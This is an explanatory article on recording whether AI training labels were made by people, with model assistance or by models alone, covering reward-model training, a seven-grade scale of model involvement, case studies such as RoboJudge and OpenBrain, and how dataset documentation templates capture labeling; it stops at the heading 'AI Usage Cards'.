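# Recording whether training labels are human, model-assisted or model-generated

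## Labels, who makes them, and why the difference is recorded

A label is a judgment attached to a piece of data, such as "this message is spam" or "this answer is better than that one". AI models learn from labels, and developers use them to test models. The annotator is whoever or whatever produces the label. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce labels as well as people do, either alone or by making a suggestion to a person who then decides. Many people still take "annotator" to mean a person, and a Google glossary defines its synonym, "labeler", that way.

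Label provenance is the record of who or what produced a label, and by which steps. The term comes from the wider study of data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where language models' data comes from, adopts a definition of data provenance as a record of the data's origins and processing. Label provenance matters a good deal in chatbot training, where developers use very large numbers of labels and often describe them as human feedback.

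### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers take a model that only continues text and train it on sample questions and answers until it replies to questions. Next, they collect judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Finally, the chatbot generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method relies on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

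PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, a documentation page for model-training software, gives an example of a label. The prompt asks what to do about a hole in one's trousers, and an annotator judges the response "Fix the hole" to be better than "Take them off." The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one item of a preference dataset, which contains many thousands of such items. The label only ranks the two responses, so the better one may still be poor.

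A single label can take several people to produce. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 items from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each item independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They either scored the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked that neither response was valid. Suppose four annotators gave the trousers item −2, −2, −1 and 2. The procedure keeps the three scores that agree best, averages them to −1.67 and rounds to −2, so the first response wins. It drops an item if the three scores still lie more than two points apart, or if any annotator found neither response valid.

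Developers usually simplify further before training. Lambert notes that even early projects with an eight-point scale reduced each rating to a binary signal, marking one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

The reward model is typically a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number, r, for each response. The most common way to train it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

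P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises toward one as A's lead grows. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen response. Suppose the annotator chose "Fix the hole." over "Take them off.", and an untrained reward model scores them at 1.2 and 0.4. The model then gives the chosen response a probability of about 0.69, and the penalty is 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other response, the penalty would be 1.17, and training would push the two scores strongly in the opposite direction. Over thousands of items, the scores come to reflect whatever features the annotators tended to favor. The formula has no term for the annotator, so a specialist's careful judgment and a program's guess affect the model equally.

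The reward model then scores new responses in place of the annotators. Wang and colleagues used theirs to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot from Meta. The algorithm they used compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. No annotator looks at these new responses, so a pattern in the original labels, good or bad, affects far more text than the annotators read. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but they need the same labels.

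### One item, three origins

The trousers item could have received its label in three different ways.

In the simplest case a person reads both responses and decides. This produces an unaided human label, meaning that the person neither saw nor used a model's output on that item in judging it. Wang and colleagues aimed for this kind. Their guidelines encouraged annotators to check facts by searching the internet and prohibited the use of language models. (Models had written the responses under comparison, as is usual. Who wrote a response and who judged it are separate matters, and a dataset can be fully human in its labels while every response in it came from a machine.)

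A label is model-assisted when a person settles it after seeing, editing or approving a model's output. For example, the annotator might ask a chatbot which advice about trousers is more useful, or see a model's verdict on the screen before deciding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project of the company Skywork AI, allowed annotators to consult search engines and many leading language models, but not to rely on them fully. For items with an objective answer, a model marked each response correct or incorrect in advance, and the annotator then still read the response "in general". That comes close to pre-annotation, in which annotators see a model's proposed label before they decide. The paper nonetheless classes the whole process as "human annotation", on the ground that the annotator remains responsible for the final judgment. The word "human" can therefore cover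 most degrees of model involvement between briefly consulting a chatbot and approving a model's label.

A model-generated label is made without a human annotator. A developer sends a model the prompt, two responses marked A and B, and often some written principles for judging them, and the model returns the letter of one response. Training on these labels instead of human ones is called AI feedback. UltraFeedback, an influential preference dataset from 2023, took its judgments from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than human annotators. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its lower cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

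After any of these routes, the stored item can look the same:

| How the label came about | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A person decided unaided | "Fix the hole." | "Take them off." |
| A person decided after seeing a model's suggestion | "Fix the hole." | "Take them off." |
| A model decided alone | "Fix the hole." | "Take them off." |

Common file formats don't record whether a person or a model labeled each row. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a popular library for training language models, defines a preference item by three fields: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It has no field for the annotator. Dataset makers can add one or describe the labeling in an accompanying document, but training runs equally well if they do neither, and the origin of the labels is then lost.

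### Where the record is lost

Information about how a label was made can first be lost with the annotator, which is also the hardest point at which to check that a label was made without a model's help. A person working at home may have a chatbot open in another window that nobody else can see. Wang and colleagues' ban on language models shows what they asked of their annotators, which is weaker evidence than a log of what the annotators did. Model use is undeclared when the buyer or user of the labels is not told about it, and this need not involve any intent to deceive. An annotator may think of a chatbot as a kind of spell-checker, or may have no way to report using one. How common undeclared use is among paid workers has to be estimated separately.

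Most developers buy labels from vendors, companies that recruit and manage the annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied annotators for the English and coding items and Translated supplied them for the other languages, more than 6,400 people in total from 77 countries and regions. In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. His complaint is about delivery in general, not hidden model use, but it shows that a buyer can't assume a vendor will deliver what it promised. A vendor may know, and even log, which tools its workers had, but the buyer will learn this only if the contract requires disclosure or the vendor volunteers it.

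Merging datasets can also lose the record. Builders of reward models often pool several public datasets that were labeled by different means. *Skywork-Reward*, an earlier paper from the same company by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), combines 81,973 pairs from seven datasets and keeps the record, listing who or what wrote the responses in each dataset and who or what judged them. By its table, people judged 13,930 pairs and GPT-4 judged 8,504. The other 59,539, nearly three quarters, were labeled by ArmoRM, another reward model.

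When a dataset comes without such a table, readers can easily mistake a mixture of labels for human ones. The same paper describes Preference 700K, a pool of eight sources in which more than half of the labels came from GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. PyTorch's documentation describes the "chosen" column as holding "the human annotator's preferred response", and its example of loading a dataset uses one called preference_700K, which, judging by its name, is the same collection. A programmer reading that page would have good reason to think that people had made all the labels.

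Large mixtures also inherit gaps in their sources' documentation. The 2025 Skywork project drew 40 million pairs from more than 40 public collections and relied on those collections' original descriptions for the share of text written by humans. All pairs with an original human label went into a pool from which the project selected items for models to relabel, so a pair that started with a human label could end up with a model-generated one. Only a record kept for each item through every step would show the change.

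The last stage at which information about labels is lost is conversion, when developers rewrite scores or categories as preference pairs. UltraFeedback originally held separate judgments on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Hugging Face provides a script that turns it into rows with a prompt, one response and a true-or-false label. WildGuardMix, another dataset in the 2024 Skywork mixture, never contained comparisons. Its labels mark whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses or complies. The Skywork team made these into pairs by choosing the refusal for a harmful prompt and the compliant answer for a harmless one. Their table gives the annotator of these pairs as human, but by this account the preferences came from a rule, and no annotator compared the two responses.

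### What the record is for

One use of the record is to judge label quality. Google's online machine learning course advises developers to get a sense of the quality and biases of machine labels before training on them, which requires knowing which labels a machine made. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated data has low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many items, but the reward model learns a consistent bias because it doesn't cancel out.

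The usual check on quality is agreement, or how often two annotators give the same label. Since some matches happen by luck, researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who match on 85 of 100 items, where guessing would have produced 50 matches, have a kappa of 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators. Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. All these measures assume the annotators worked independently. If they consulted the same chatbot, their agreement partly measures how consistent the chatbot is, so a high figure can mislead.

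The record also helps to avoid circular evaluation. Developers test a model by comparing its outputs with ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. Korn and Welty (2026) note in *Building better AI benchmarks* that ground truth usually relies on humans. When it comes from a model, the test may favor systems that learned from that model. Wang and colleagues criticize RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, for this reason. GPT-4 determined the right answer to some of its harder chat questions, which they say favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Such a reward model can score well by matching those preferences, including any mistaken ones. Developers can spot the overlap only if they know where both the training labels and the test labels came from.

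Recording the difference also helps in finding out whose preferences a model has learned. For human labels, Lambert asks, among other things, whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether they are diverse enough to represent a population. For model-generated labels, one has to examine the data behind the model that made them. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on model-generated data can add a second layer of unknown sources. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the newest chatbots is unknown, so it is hard to know whether to examine the annotators or the labeling model's data.

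## Degrees of model involvement in a label

The terms "model-assisted" and "model-generated" each cover very different amounts of human judgment. Suppose two vendors each deliver 100 labels. At one vendor, annotators labeled 97 items without any model and asked a chatbot about the other 3. At the other, a model filled in all 100 labels, and annotators changed 2 and left 98 exactly as the model proposed. Both vendors could honestly describe their batch as human labels made with AI assistance.

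The term "model-generated" also covers different cases. People may have checked a sample of the labels or none of them. The model that made the labels may have learned from human labels or from those of another model, whose mistakes it could repeat.

### Seven grades and a test for each

A finer scale needs a clear test for each grade, so that two people who know how a label came about would give it the same grade. Seven grades cover the common cases:

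| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The annotator neither saw nor used a model's output on this item. |
| Consulted | The annotator could have finished the item without a model but chose to ask one. |
| Suggested | The annotator saw a model's output before deciding, as a fixed part of the work, and still had to enter a label. |
| Reviewed | A model's label was already in place. A person looked at it and either approved or corrected it. |
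| Sampled | No person looked at this label, but people checked a random sample of the same batch. |
| Unchecked | No person looked at this label or at a random sample of its batch. |
| Second-generation | No person looked at this label, and the model that made it learned from labels that a model had made. |

Consulted, suggested and reviewed labels are model-assisted, and the last three grades are model-generated. The grades are ordered by how much a person contributed, not by accuracy. A specialist who reviews a good model's labels may well make fewer mistakes than a tired annotator working unaided.

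Suggested and reviewed workflows differ in what happens if the annotator does nothing. In a suggested workflow the item stays blank, while in a reviewed workflow the model's answer becomes the label. An inattentive annotator therefore leaves a visible gap in the first and a model-generated label that looks reviewed in the second. One project can use several grades. The 2025 Skywork project, for example, allowed consulted labels, but its labels for items with an objective answer are closer to suggested.

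Checking a random sample gives an estimate of a batch's error rate but doesn't correct errors in the unchecked labels. Suppose people check 300 labels drawn at random from 100,000 and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 0.01. So the batch could still contain roughly 1,000 wrong labels, and nobody would know which they were. The 300 checked labels now belong to the reviewed grade.

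The second-generation grade differs from the others because it concerns the labeling model's training. If a person reviews such a model's output item by item, the labels count as reviewed, and the model's training history belongs in the record beside its name.

### Who proposed, who decided and who wrote the reasons

A grade of model involvement can still blur who proposed a label, who decided on it, and who wrote the reasons attached to it. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which these roles are split. Its model judges computer-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. Each video gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for physical realism and one for how well it carries out a written instruction. The training set has 12,351 videos and 24,702 scores.

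Three commercial models, Gemini-3.5-Flash, GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.1-Lite, proposed scores and filled in a short checklist of faults. The team averaged the three scores to form a draft. A human annotator then reviewed the draft, corrected it where the models had missed or overstated a fault, and wrote a brief note pointing to the evidence in the video. GPT-5.5 rewrote the note as a structured explanation consistent with the annotator's score.

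Models proposed each score and a person decided it, so the scores are reviewed labels. For the explanations, a person wrote the first version and GPT-5.5 rewrote it. In the workflow as Ma and colleagues describe it, no person checks the rewritten text. They trained their judge, RoboJudge-9B, on the explanations as well as the scores, so it could pick up GPT-5.5's phrasing and any detail GPT-5.5 added, along with the people's verdicts. Ma and colleagues describe the data as "human-verified scores and model-assisted rationales", a distinction that would be lost if the whole dataset were labelled "human-verified".

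Averaging also discards information. Proposals of 3, 3 and 3 produce a draft of 3, and so do proposals of 1, 3 and 5. An annotator who sees only the average can't tell that the models' proposals differed in the second case, and neither can anyone who later reads a record that contains only the average.

The description of the workflow doesn't include how often annotators changed a draft score. Other results in the paper suggest that careful reviewers should have changed many. On a separate test set of 800 videos, Gemini-3.5-Flash gave exactly the human score 34% of the time, GPT-5.5 41% and Seed-2.1-Lite 42%. The average of the three may match human scores more often, and even after four rounds of practice, pairs of annotators gave identical scores only 53% of the time. Still, if annotators had changed only 5% of the drafts, there would be reason to suspect that they mostly approved them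 without careful review.

Some evidence suggests that the people did contribute. The trained judge's scores had a correlation of 0.719 with the human test scores, compared with 0.562 to 0.619 for the three models that produced the drafts. Part of that gain could come from the averaging or the training method, and a count of changed scores would help to separate these explanations.

Ma and colleagues labeled the test set differently. One annotator scored each video, a second reviewed the scores, and an expert settled the final label. No model proposed a score at any step, so the test labels are unaided, as far as the described procedure goes. The training labels are reviewed, although the same pool of 20 annotators worked on both sets.

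### What existing schemes record

Biologists and linguists had to record the origin of labels well before chatbots arrived. Biologists built one of the most detailed schemes for the Gene Ontology, a shared resource of statements about what genes do. Each statement, or annotation, includes an evidence code, and Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six categories. One code, for example, marks a function that researchers observed in a direct laboratory test. At the other end, the code IEA ("inferred from electronic annotation") marks annotations that nobody reviewed manually. Codes for computational analysis fall in between and involve, in the guide's words, "a varying degree of curatorial input". (Curators are the specialists who maintain the annotations.)

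Each annotation has its own code, so a user can filter out every unreviewed one. This would remove almost all the annotations, since EBI, the European bioinformatics institute that runs a large database of them, puts the electronic share at more than 99%.

A short code can't describe a procedure, so Gene Ontology also keeps reference records for its methods. One of these, UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by transferring manual GO annotations* (2015), explains how curators write a rule by hand and attach terms to it. Software then gives those terms to every unreviewed protein that meets the rule's conditions. The annotations get the code IEA because a program assigned them, although people wrote the rule.

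The Gene Ontology evidence codes have two limits as a record of model involvement. First, the IEA code for electronic annotations does not distinguish a method whose output was sampled and checked from one whose output was not. According to Gene Ontology's *GO Annotations*, people generally review a sample of these annotations extensively, but not each one. Second, the codes grade the evidence for a statement, not how the curator worked. If a chatbot pointed a curator to the right experiment in a paper, the correct code would still be the one for an experiment.

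Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks, which are texts with grammatical labels on every word. In its first version, each treebank's documentation had one field for the source of the data, with the values automatic, semi-automatic and manual. Universal Dependencies' *Release checklist* roughly defined "manual" as meaning that a person had checked every word of every sentence. A text that a program labeled and a person then checked in full would therefore count as manual, just like one that a person labeled from scratch, so "manual" covers both reviewed and unaided labels on the seven-grade scale.

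For version 2, the *Release checklist* replaced the single field with a separate one for each type of label, such as parts of speech and lemmas (the dictionary forms of words). For example, Universal Dependencies' *UD French GSD*, the page for a French treebank of about 400,000 words, describes the lemmas as "assigned by a program, with some manual corrections, but not a full manual verification". It doesn't list which lemmas people corrected. For parts of speech, people had annotated the text in a different style, a program converted their labels, and people corrected some of the results. Universal Dependencies' *UD French PUD* describes another French treebank, whose lemmas people annotated manually. Someone who tests a program for finding lemmas on both treebanks would compare it with human decisions on French PUD and mostly with another program's output on French GSD.

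Open Images, Google's public collection of about nine million photographs, records the source of each label in a column of its label files. For labels that name something in a picture, the column separates those verified by Google's annotators, those verified by users of a crowdsourcing app, and those that came straight from a machine. For boxes around objects in the training data, it shows whether a person drew the box by clicking on the object's outermost points or approved one that an algorithm had produced, which is close to the difference between unaided and reviewed labels.

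Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of public AI datasets, has a much coarser field called annotations_creators that applies to the whole dataset. Common values are "crowdsourced", "expert-generated", "machine-generated" and "found" (for labels that already existed). A dataset maker can list several values but can't use the field to record their proportions or which rows each one describes. If crowdworkers approved a model's labels, either "crowdsourced" or "machine-generated" would be defensible.

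The problem gets worse when one dataset builds on another. The Hugging Face page for *ANTILLES*, a part-of-speech dataset, lists French GSD as its basis. The part-of-speech labels in French GSD were manually annotated, automatically converted and partly corrected, and no combination of the usual values can express that history. A datasheet has more room for it because the dataset's maker answers a standard list of questions in prose.

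### Tracing the labeling model in OpenBrain

Even when a record correctly gives "machine-generated", readers still don't know what the machine learned from. *OpenBrain* (2026), a release of 35,838 labeled brain scans from 607 public datasets, shows how much that information can add. The label for each scan is a parcellation, a three-dimensional map that assigns each small cube of the image to one of 110 brain regions or to the background. Drawing so many maps by hand would take too long, so ModernSurfer, a model built by a separate research group, produced all of them. The OpenBrain team published its output unedited.

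The paper also reports that ModernSurfer's developers trained it on 1,104 scans labeled by FreeSurfer, a widely used automatic program, with no manual relabeling, so the OpenBrain maps are second-generation labels.

This ancestry changes how one should read the test results. Researchers usually compare two parcellations with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (cubes in both regions) / (cubes in region A + cubes in region B)

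If a model and a reference each assign 100 cubes to a region and share 82 of them, the score is 0.82. ModernSurfer's average score across regions was 0.890 and 0.865 on two collections whose reference labels derive from FreeSurfer, and 0.820 on a third, Mindboggle-101, whose reference labels were made by hand. Differences between the scans could explain the drop, but it is also what one would expect if ModernSurfer had learned FreeSurfer's labeling patterns and the first two tests scored it higher for reproducing them. Readers would have no reason to trust the lowest score most without the record of ModernSurfer's training.

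No person approved the individual maps, so the OpenBrain team assessed each one automatically. Two other models mapped every scan, and the team ran seven checks for signs of trouble, such as a map that spills outside the brain or disagreement among the three models. The team ranked each scan against the others on every check and averaged the seven ranks into a risk score. A scan at the 10th percentile of risk on six checks and the 80th on the seventh would score (6 × 0.10 + 0.80) / 7 = 0.20. The lowest-scoring quarter of scans forms a "high confidence" tier.

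The scores seem useful. Models trained on 1,000 lower-risk scans beat models trained on 1,000 random ones by 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points of Dice. The gain on the manual Mindboggle labels was 3.6 points, so a shared FreeSurfer style can't fully explain it. Better images may explain part of the gain, since image quality was also a factor in the selection and the two groups of scans came from different mixes of sources.

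A reader could still mistake "high confidence" for human approval, which the paper warns against. Scans in the top and bottom tiers have the same grade. People looked at some failure cases during development, but a selection of failures can't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest, so the release doesn't qualify as sampled either.

### One record for each label, or one for the whole dataset

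The same model and procedure produced all 35,838 OpenBrain maps, so one statement about the labeling model covers them all. One record per dataset is enough when every label went through the same steps with the same model version and no person made choices that varied from item to item.

Sometimes the steps differ only between splits, the portions of a dataset used for training and testing. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model's internal activity can predict if its answer to a mathematics problem will be right, which required labeling answers as correct or incorrect. For answers from one model, GPT-4o mini labeled the training and validation data, and paid master's students labeled the test data. For answers from a second model, GPT-4o mini labeled everything. One line per split describes this fully and lets readers treat the second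 model's results with the caution the researchers advise. Where the researchers had both kinds of label, people and GPT-4o mini agreed on 91% to 95% of the answers.

A record kept for each split becomes unreliable if someone later moves items between splits. For example, the French GSD treebank's maintainers moved some sentences from the development set to the test set to make the test set large enough. The test set now has 416 sentences, and 118 of them still have identifiers beginning with "fr-ud-dev". If different annotators had labeled the two splits, those identifiers would be the only way to match each sentence with the right description. Merging datasets carries the same risk, so each item needs at least an identifier that can be traced to its source.

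Each label needs its own record when annotators can treat items differently. In a consulted workflow, the annotator asks a model about only some items. In a reviewed workflow, the annotator changes some of the model's labels and keeps the rest. A dataset-wide statement can give at most the rate of consultation or change. A developer who wants to train only on the changed labels, or to test whether the unchanged ones are worse, needs to know which labels the annotator changed.

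Automatic steps can vary too. One of OpenBrain's checks compares the size of each brain region with a normal range. The team calculated this range separately for each source with at least 30 scans and pooled the data for smaller sources. Of the 4,351 scans checked against the pooled range, 33% reached the high-confidence tier, compared with 24% of the others. The release therefore includes a table showing which range applied to each scan.

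### A minimal record for each label

Four fields are enough to place a label on the scale and to answer the questions about proposing, deciding and explaining. Here they are with entries for one label each from RoboJudge's training set, the student-labeled test set of Afzal and colleagues, and OpenBrain:

| Field | RoboJudge training score | Mathematics test label | OpenBrain map |
|---|---|---|---|
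| Grade | Reviewed | Unaided | Second-generation |
| Model, version and role | Gemini-3.5-Flash, GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.1-Lite proposed; GPT-5.5 rewrote the reasons | None | ModernSurfer decided; its training labels came from FreeSurfer 7.4.1 |
| What the annotator saw | Video, draft score and draft checklist | Problem, reference answer and the model's answer | No annotator |
| Label changed? | Yes or no, for each score | Does not apply | No |

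The grade shows whether a person or a model made the decision. The model field needs to include each model's role as well as its name, because a name alone would not show that GPT-5.5 both proposed scores and rewrote reasons in RoboJudge. It also needs the exact version, because companies often update a model without changing its product name. "ChatGPT" alone would not be enough to reproduce a label or look up the model's known errors.

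The third field should describe what the annotator saw on screen. A draft score, a score with a written argument and three separate scores are different kinds of suggestion, and only experiments can show how strongly each one influences people. The entry should also mention anything deliberately hidden from the annotator. Ma and colleagues, for instance, hid which program had generated each video and withheld the instruction from annotators judging physical realism.

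The last field needs at least a yes or no, but storing the model's proposal next to the final label is better. If the draft score was 3 and the final score is 4, a later user can see the size and direction of the correction. Over many items, they can see whether people mainly corrected the model for being too strict or too lenient. An unchanged label remains ambiguous, since the annotator may have agreed after careful thought or accepted the proposal without checking it. Recording the time spent on each item would help a little in telling these cases apart.

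Annotation software can fill in most of these fields automatically because it already stores the model's proposal and the person's answer. If an annotator uses a chatbot in another window, however, the record depends on the annotator reporting it. The grade field therefore needs an "unknown" value for cases where the people who collected the label neither logged model use nor asked about it. If the field were left blank, readers might assume that a person worked unaided.

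## What dataset documentation templates ask about labeling

Dataset makers can start from one of several published templates to record how labels were produced. Some are long questionnaires for human readers, and others are short lists of fields that software can process. A simple way to test a template is to imagine an author who answers every question truthfully but volunteers nothing. Would this author have to disclose that a model produced all the labels, and would that still be true if people had reviewed and approved each one?

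Most templates would reveal a model's role in labeling if it worked alone, but not if people approved its labels. One conference rule from 2026 explicitly covers model labels that people approved.

### Datasheets and data statements

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that datasets, like electronic components, come with a datasheet that lists their properties and recommended uses. They posted a draft in March 2018, refined its questions over about two years and published the final version in 2021, which has 57 questions according to the learning site 1Cademy.

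The question most likely to reveal that a model produced the labels is how the creators acquired the data. The options are that the data was directly observable, that people reported it, or that the creators "indirectly inferred/derived" it from other data. One example of inferred data is "model-based guesses for age or language". If people reported the data or the creators inferred it, the follow-up question is whether anyone verified it, and how. This covers model-generated labels fairly well, since a model's "urgent" label on a message is a guess based on the text.

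The question works less well for pre-annotation. It concerns "the data associated with each instance", which an author could take to mean the message and not its label. An author who does include the label may still see it as a person's judgment, because a person approved it, and so think the option for model guesses doesn't apply.

The other questions are easier to answer without mentioning a model:

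- The question about who took part in collection gives "students, crowdworkers, contractors" as examples, all of them people, and asks how much they earned.
- The labeling section asks whether the creators did any "preprocessing/cleaning/labeling" and requests a description, which can be a single sentence.
- A further question asks whether the software used for labeling is available. A model is software, but "no" is a complete answer.
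- A broad question asks whether anything about the labeling "might impact future uses". It would catch pre-annotation only if the author already suspected that the model's suggestions had affected the labels.

Gebru and colleagues completed this list before chatbots made it easy to get a draft label for almost any task, and they encouraged others to adapt it. Amazon Web Services did so in *RAIDP04-BP05 Document the characteristics of each dataset using a datasheet*, which advises customers to describe the "human or machine annotators" behind a dataset. Following this advice would reveal when a model labeled the data alone, but if a person approved a model's labels, the datasheet's author could describe only the person and leave out the model.

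Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, a similar document for language data, in 2018. According to 1Cademy, they cover the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, and the demographics of speakers and annotators. Demographic questions apply only to people, so if contractors had approved a model's labels, the author could describe the contractors in full without mentioning the model, and the statement would still look complete.

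### Data Cards and CrowdWorkSheets

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a structured summary, meant to be quicker to read than a datasheet, that Google researchers developed with 12 teams at a large technology company. The template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* (2022) separates human and machine labels in two places. An overview table has separate rows for the numbers of "Algorithmic Labels" and "Human Labels". Later, a checklist of annotator types includes "Machine-Generated" alongside experts, contractors, crowdworkers and other kinds of human annotator.

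An author whose labels all came straight from a model would therefore have to disclose that. But the template doesn't specify which row to use for labels that a model proposed and people approved, so an author could defensibly write either "Human Labels: 20,000" or "Algorithmic Labels: 20,000". Hugging Face's annotations_creators field has the same weakness, as does the data card guide for GEM, a benchmark for text generation, which asks whether annotations were "produced by humans or machine generated".

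The Google template has a section on human validators, with fields for their number, training and selection. An author who considers the people approving a model's labels to be validators would probably fill it in and mention the model, while one who considers them annotators would describe them under the annotator heading instead. The template also has a field called "Human Oversight Measure(s)" for each kind of data cleaning, such as filling in missing values, but none for annotation. Google Research now presents the playbook as a historical example that may not reflect current practice.

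*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed form about annotators. Its 25 questions cover task wording, choice of annotators, platform, pay, disagreement and later updates, but none is about whether annotators saw a model's output.

Two questions come close to asking whether a model suggested the labels. One asks for the "precise instructions that were provided to annotators", which would reveal a model if the instructions mentioned its suggestions. They might not mention them if a suggested label appeared on the screen already selected. The other asks how annotators' individual responses relate to the final labels. An author could truthfully answer that each final label is the annotator's response, since approving a suggested label is a response.

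The paper's worked example is a hypothetical project in which people rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The sample answers describe pilot studies of the wording, above-minimum pay and a filter for responses submitted too quickly. These answers would be true whether or not the raters saw a model's rating beside each tweet, so even careful documentation can omit model assistance.

### Croissant and the 2026 conference rule

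MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. According to the Open Data Institute, more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have Croissant metadata. Hosting sites automatically generate only the core fields, such as the dataset's name, license and file structure, so that figure is weak evidence that their labels are documented.

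The fields about labeling are in an extension, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), where RAI stands for "responsible AI". It defines 20 properties, of which six concern labeling. Three of these could bring out a model:

- **machineAnnotationTools** is a "list of software used for data annotation". An honest author should include a model that drafted labels.
- **dataAnnotationProtocol** is a free description of the labels, including "how these were created or authored". It may or may not mention a model.
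- **annotationsPerItem** is the "number of human labels per dataset item". The answer is 1 for an item that one person labeled unaided, and also 1 for an item where one person approved a model's label.

The specification's examples for machineAnnotationTools are programs that extract concepts or names from text. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) write in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* that labels can come from human input "or machine annotations", which again leaves it unclear how to treat labels produced by both. In FAIR², a specification that builds on Croissant, the property covers tools used to "pre-label or assist annotation", but it is optional. Even when the property is filled in, it doesn't show what each tool did.

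NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has the strongest requirement. Its datasets track made Croissant files mandatory in 2025. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that dataset submissions for 2026 also had to include responsible-AI metadata. An early version of the guidelines listed all 20 properties, to be filled in "where relevant". The later version requires eight fields, and leaving them out "may constitute grounds for rejection".

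The list of eight omits machineAnnotationTools and covers annotation under prov:wasGeneratedBy, a field in which authors describe the "human teams, synthetic agents and platforms" that collected, annotated or processed the data. An author who fills it in honestly would have to name any model that suggested labels, even if people approved every label.

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing these fields, asks about model-assisted labeling more directly than any of the other templates. Its instructions mention "pre-annotation" and give the example of a language model that does the initial labeling before human annotators review it. They tell authors to "describe that interaction clearly", explaining that the quality and bias of the final labels depend on both the model and the annotators.

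Another of the eight fields, a yes-or-no flag for synthetic data, is less useful. The editor defines synthetic data as "any synthetically generated content", so an author could reasonably answer "no" for real messages with model-made labels, counting only the messages as content. Software may also store the flag under different names. MIT's *RAI Metadata*, the guide to a tool that writes Croissant files, notes that version 1.0 of the responsible-AI vocabulary has no term for the flag, so the tool saves it under its own prefix. The same tool lets authors mark each participant in an activity as synthetic or not. A labeling step could therefore list both a human team and a model, though the mark alone wouldn't show which of them proposed the labels.

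### One dataset in two templates

Suppose a phone company releases 20,000 customer messages, each labeled "urgent" or "not urgent". A language model proposed a label for every message, and twelve contractors reviewed the proposals, approving 19,400 and changing 600. A second contractor, who could also see the model's proposals, reviewed 1,000 of the messages, and the two reviewers agreed on 96% of them. These are reviewed labels on the seven-grade scale.

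The company's author fills in the datasheet truthfully and volunteers nothing:

| Datasheet question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does each instance have a label? | Yes, "urgent" or "not urgent". |
| How did you acquire the data? | It is directly observable. Customers wrote the messages. |
| Who took part, and what did they earn? | Twelve contractors, at $20 an hour. |
| Did you do any labeling? | Yes. A contractor settled the label of every message, following written guidelines. |
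| Is the labeling software available? | No. |
| Are there errors or sources of noise? | Some. Two contractors agreed on 96% of a sample of 1,000 messages. |

Every answer is accurate, but a reader would almost certainly conclude that people had labeled the messages unaided.

The same author then completes the NeurIPS fields, of which these four bear on the labels:

| NeurIPS field | Answer |
|---|---|
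| rai:hasSyntheticData | False. Customers wrote all the messages. |
| prov:wasDerivedFrom | A link to the company's message archive. |
| rai:dataBiases | All the messages are in English and come from one company's customers. |
| prov:wasGeneratedBy | Twelve contractors and a language model labeled the messages on a commercial platform. Two contractors agreed on 96% of a sample of 1,000. |

This time the reader learns that a model took part, but the last answer would also fit a project in which the model labeled half the messages and contractors labeled the rest. An author who follows the editor's instructions also has to state that the model proposed every label and a contractor reviewed each one, which is enough to assign a grade.

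Neither template requires the author to report that contractors changed only 3% of the labels. Without that figure, the 96% agreement looks more impressive than it is. If two reviewers each change 3% of the same proposed labels, they will agree on at least 94% of the items, even if they choose which labels to change at random.

### AI Usage Cards

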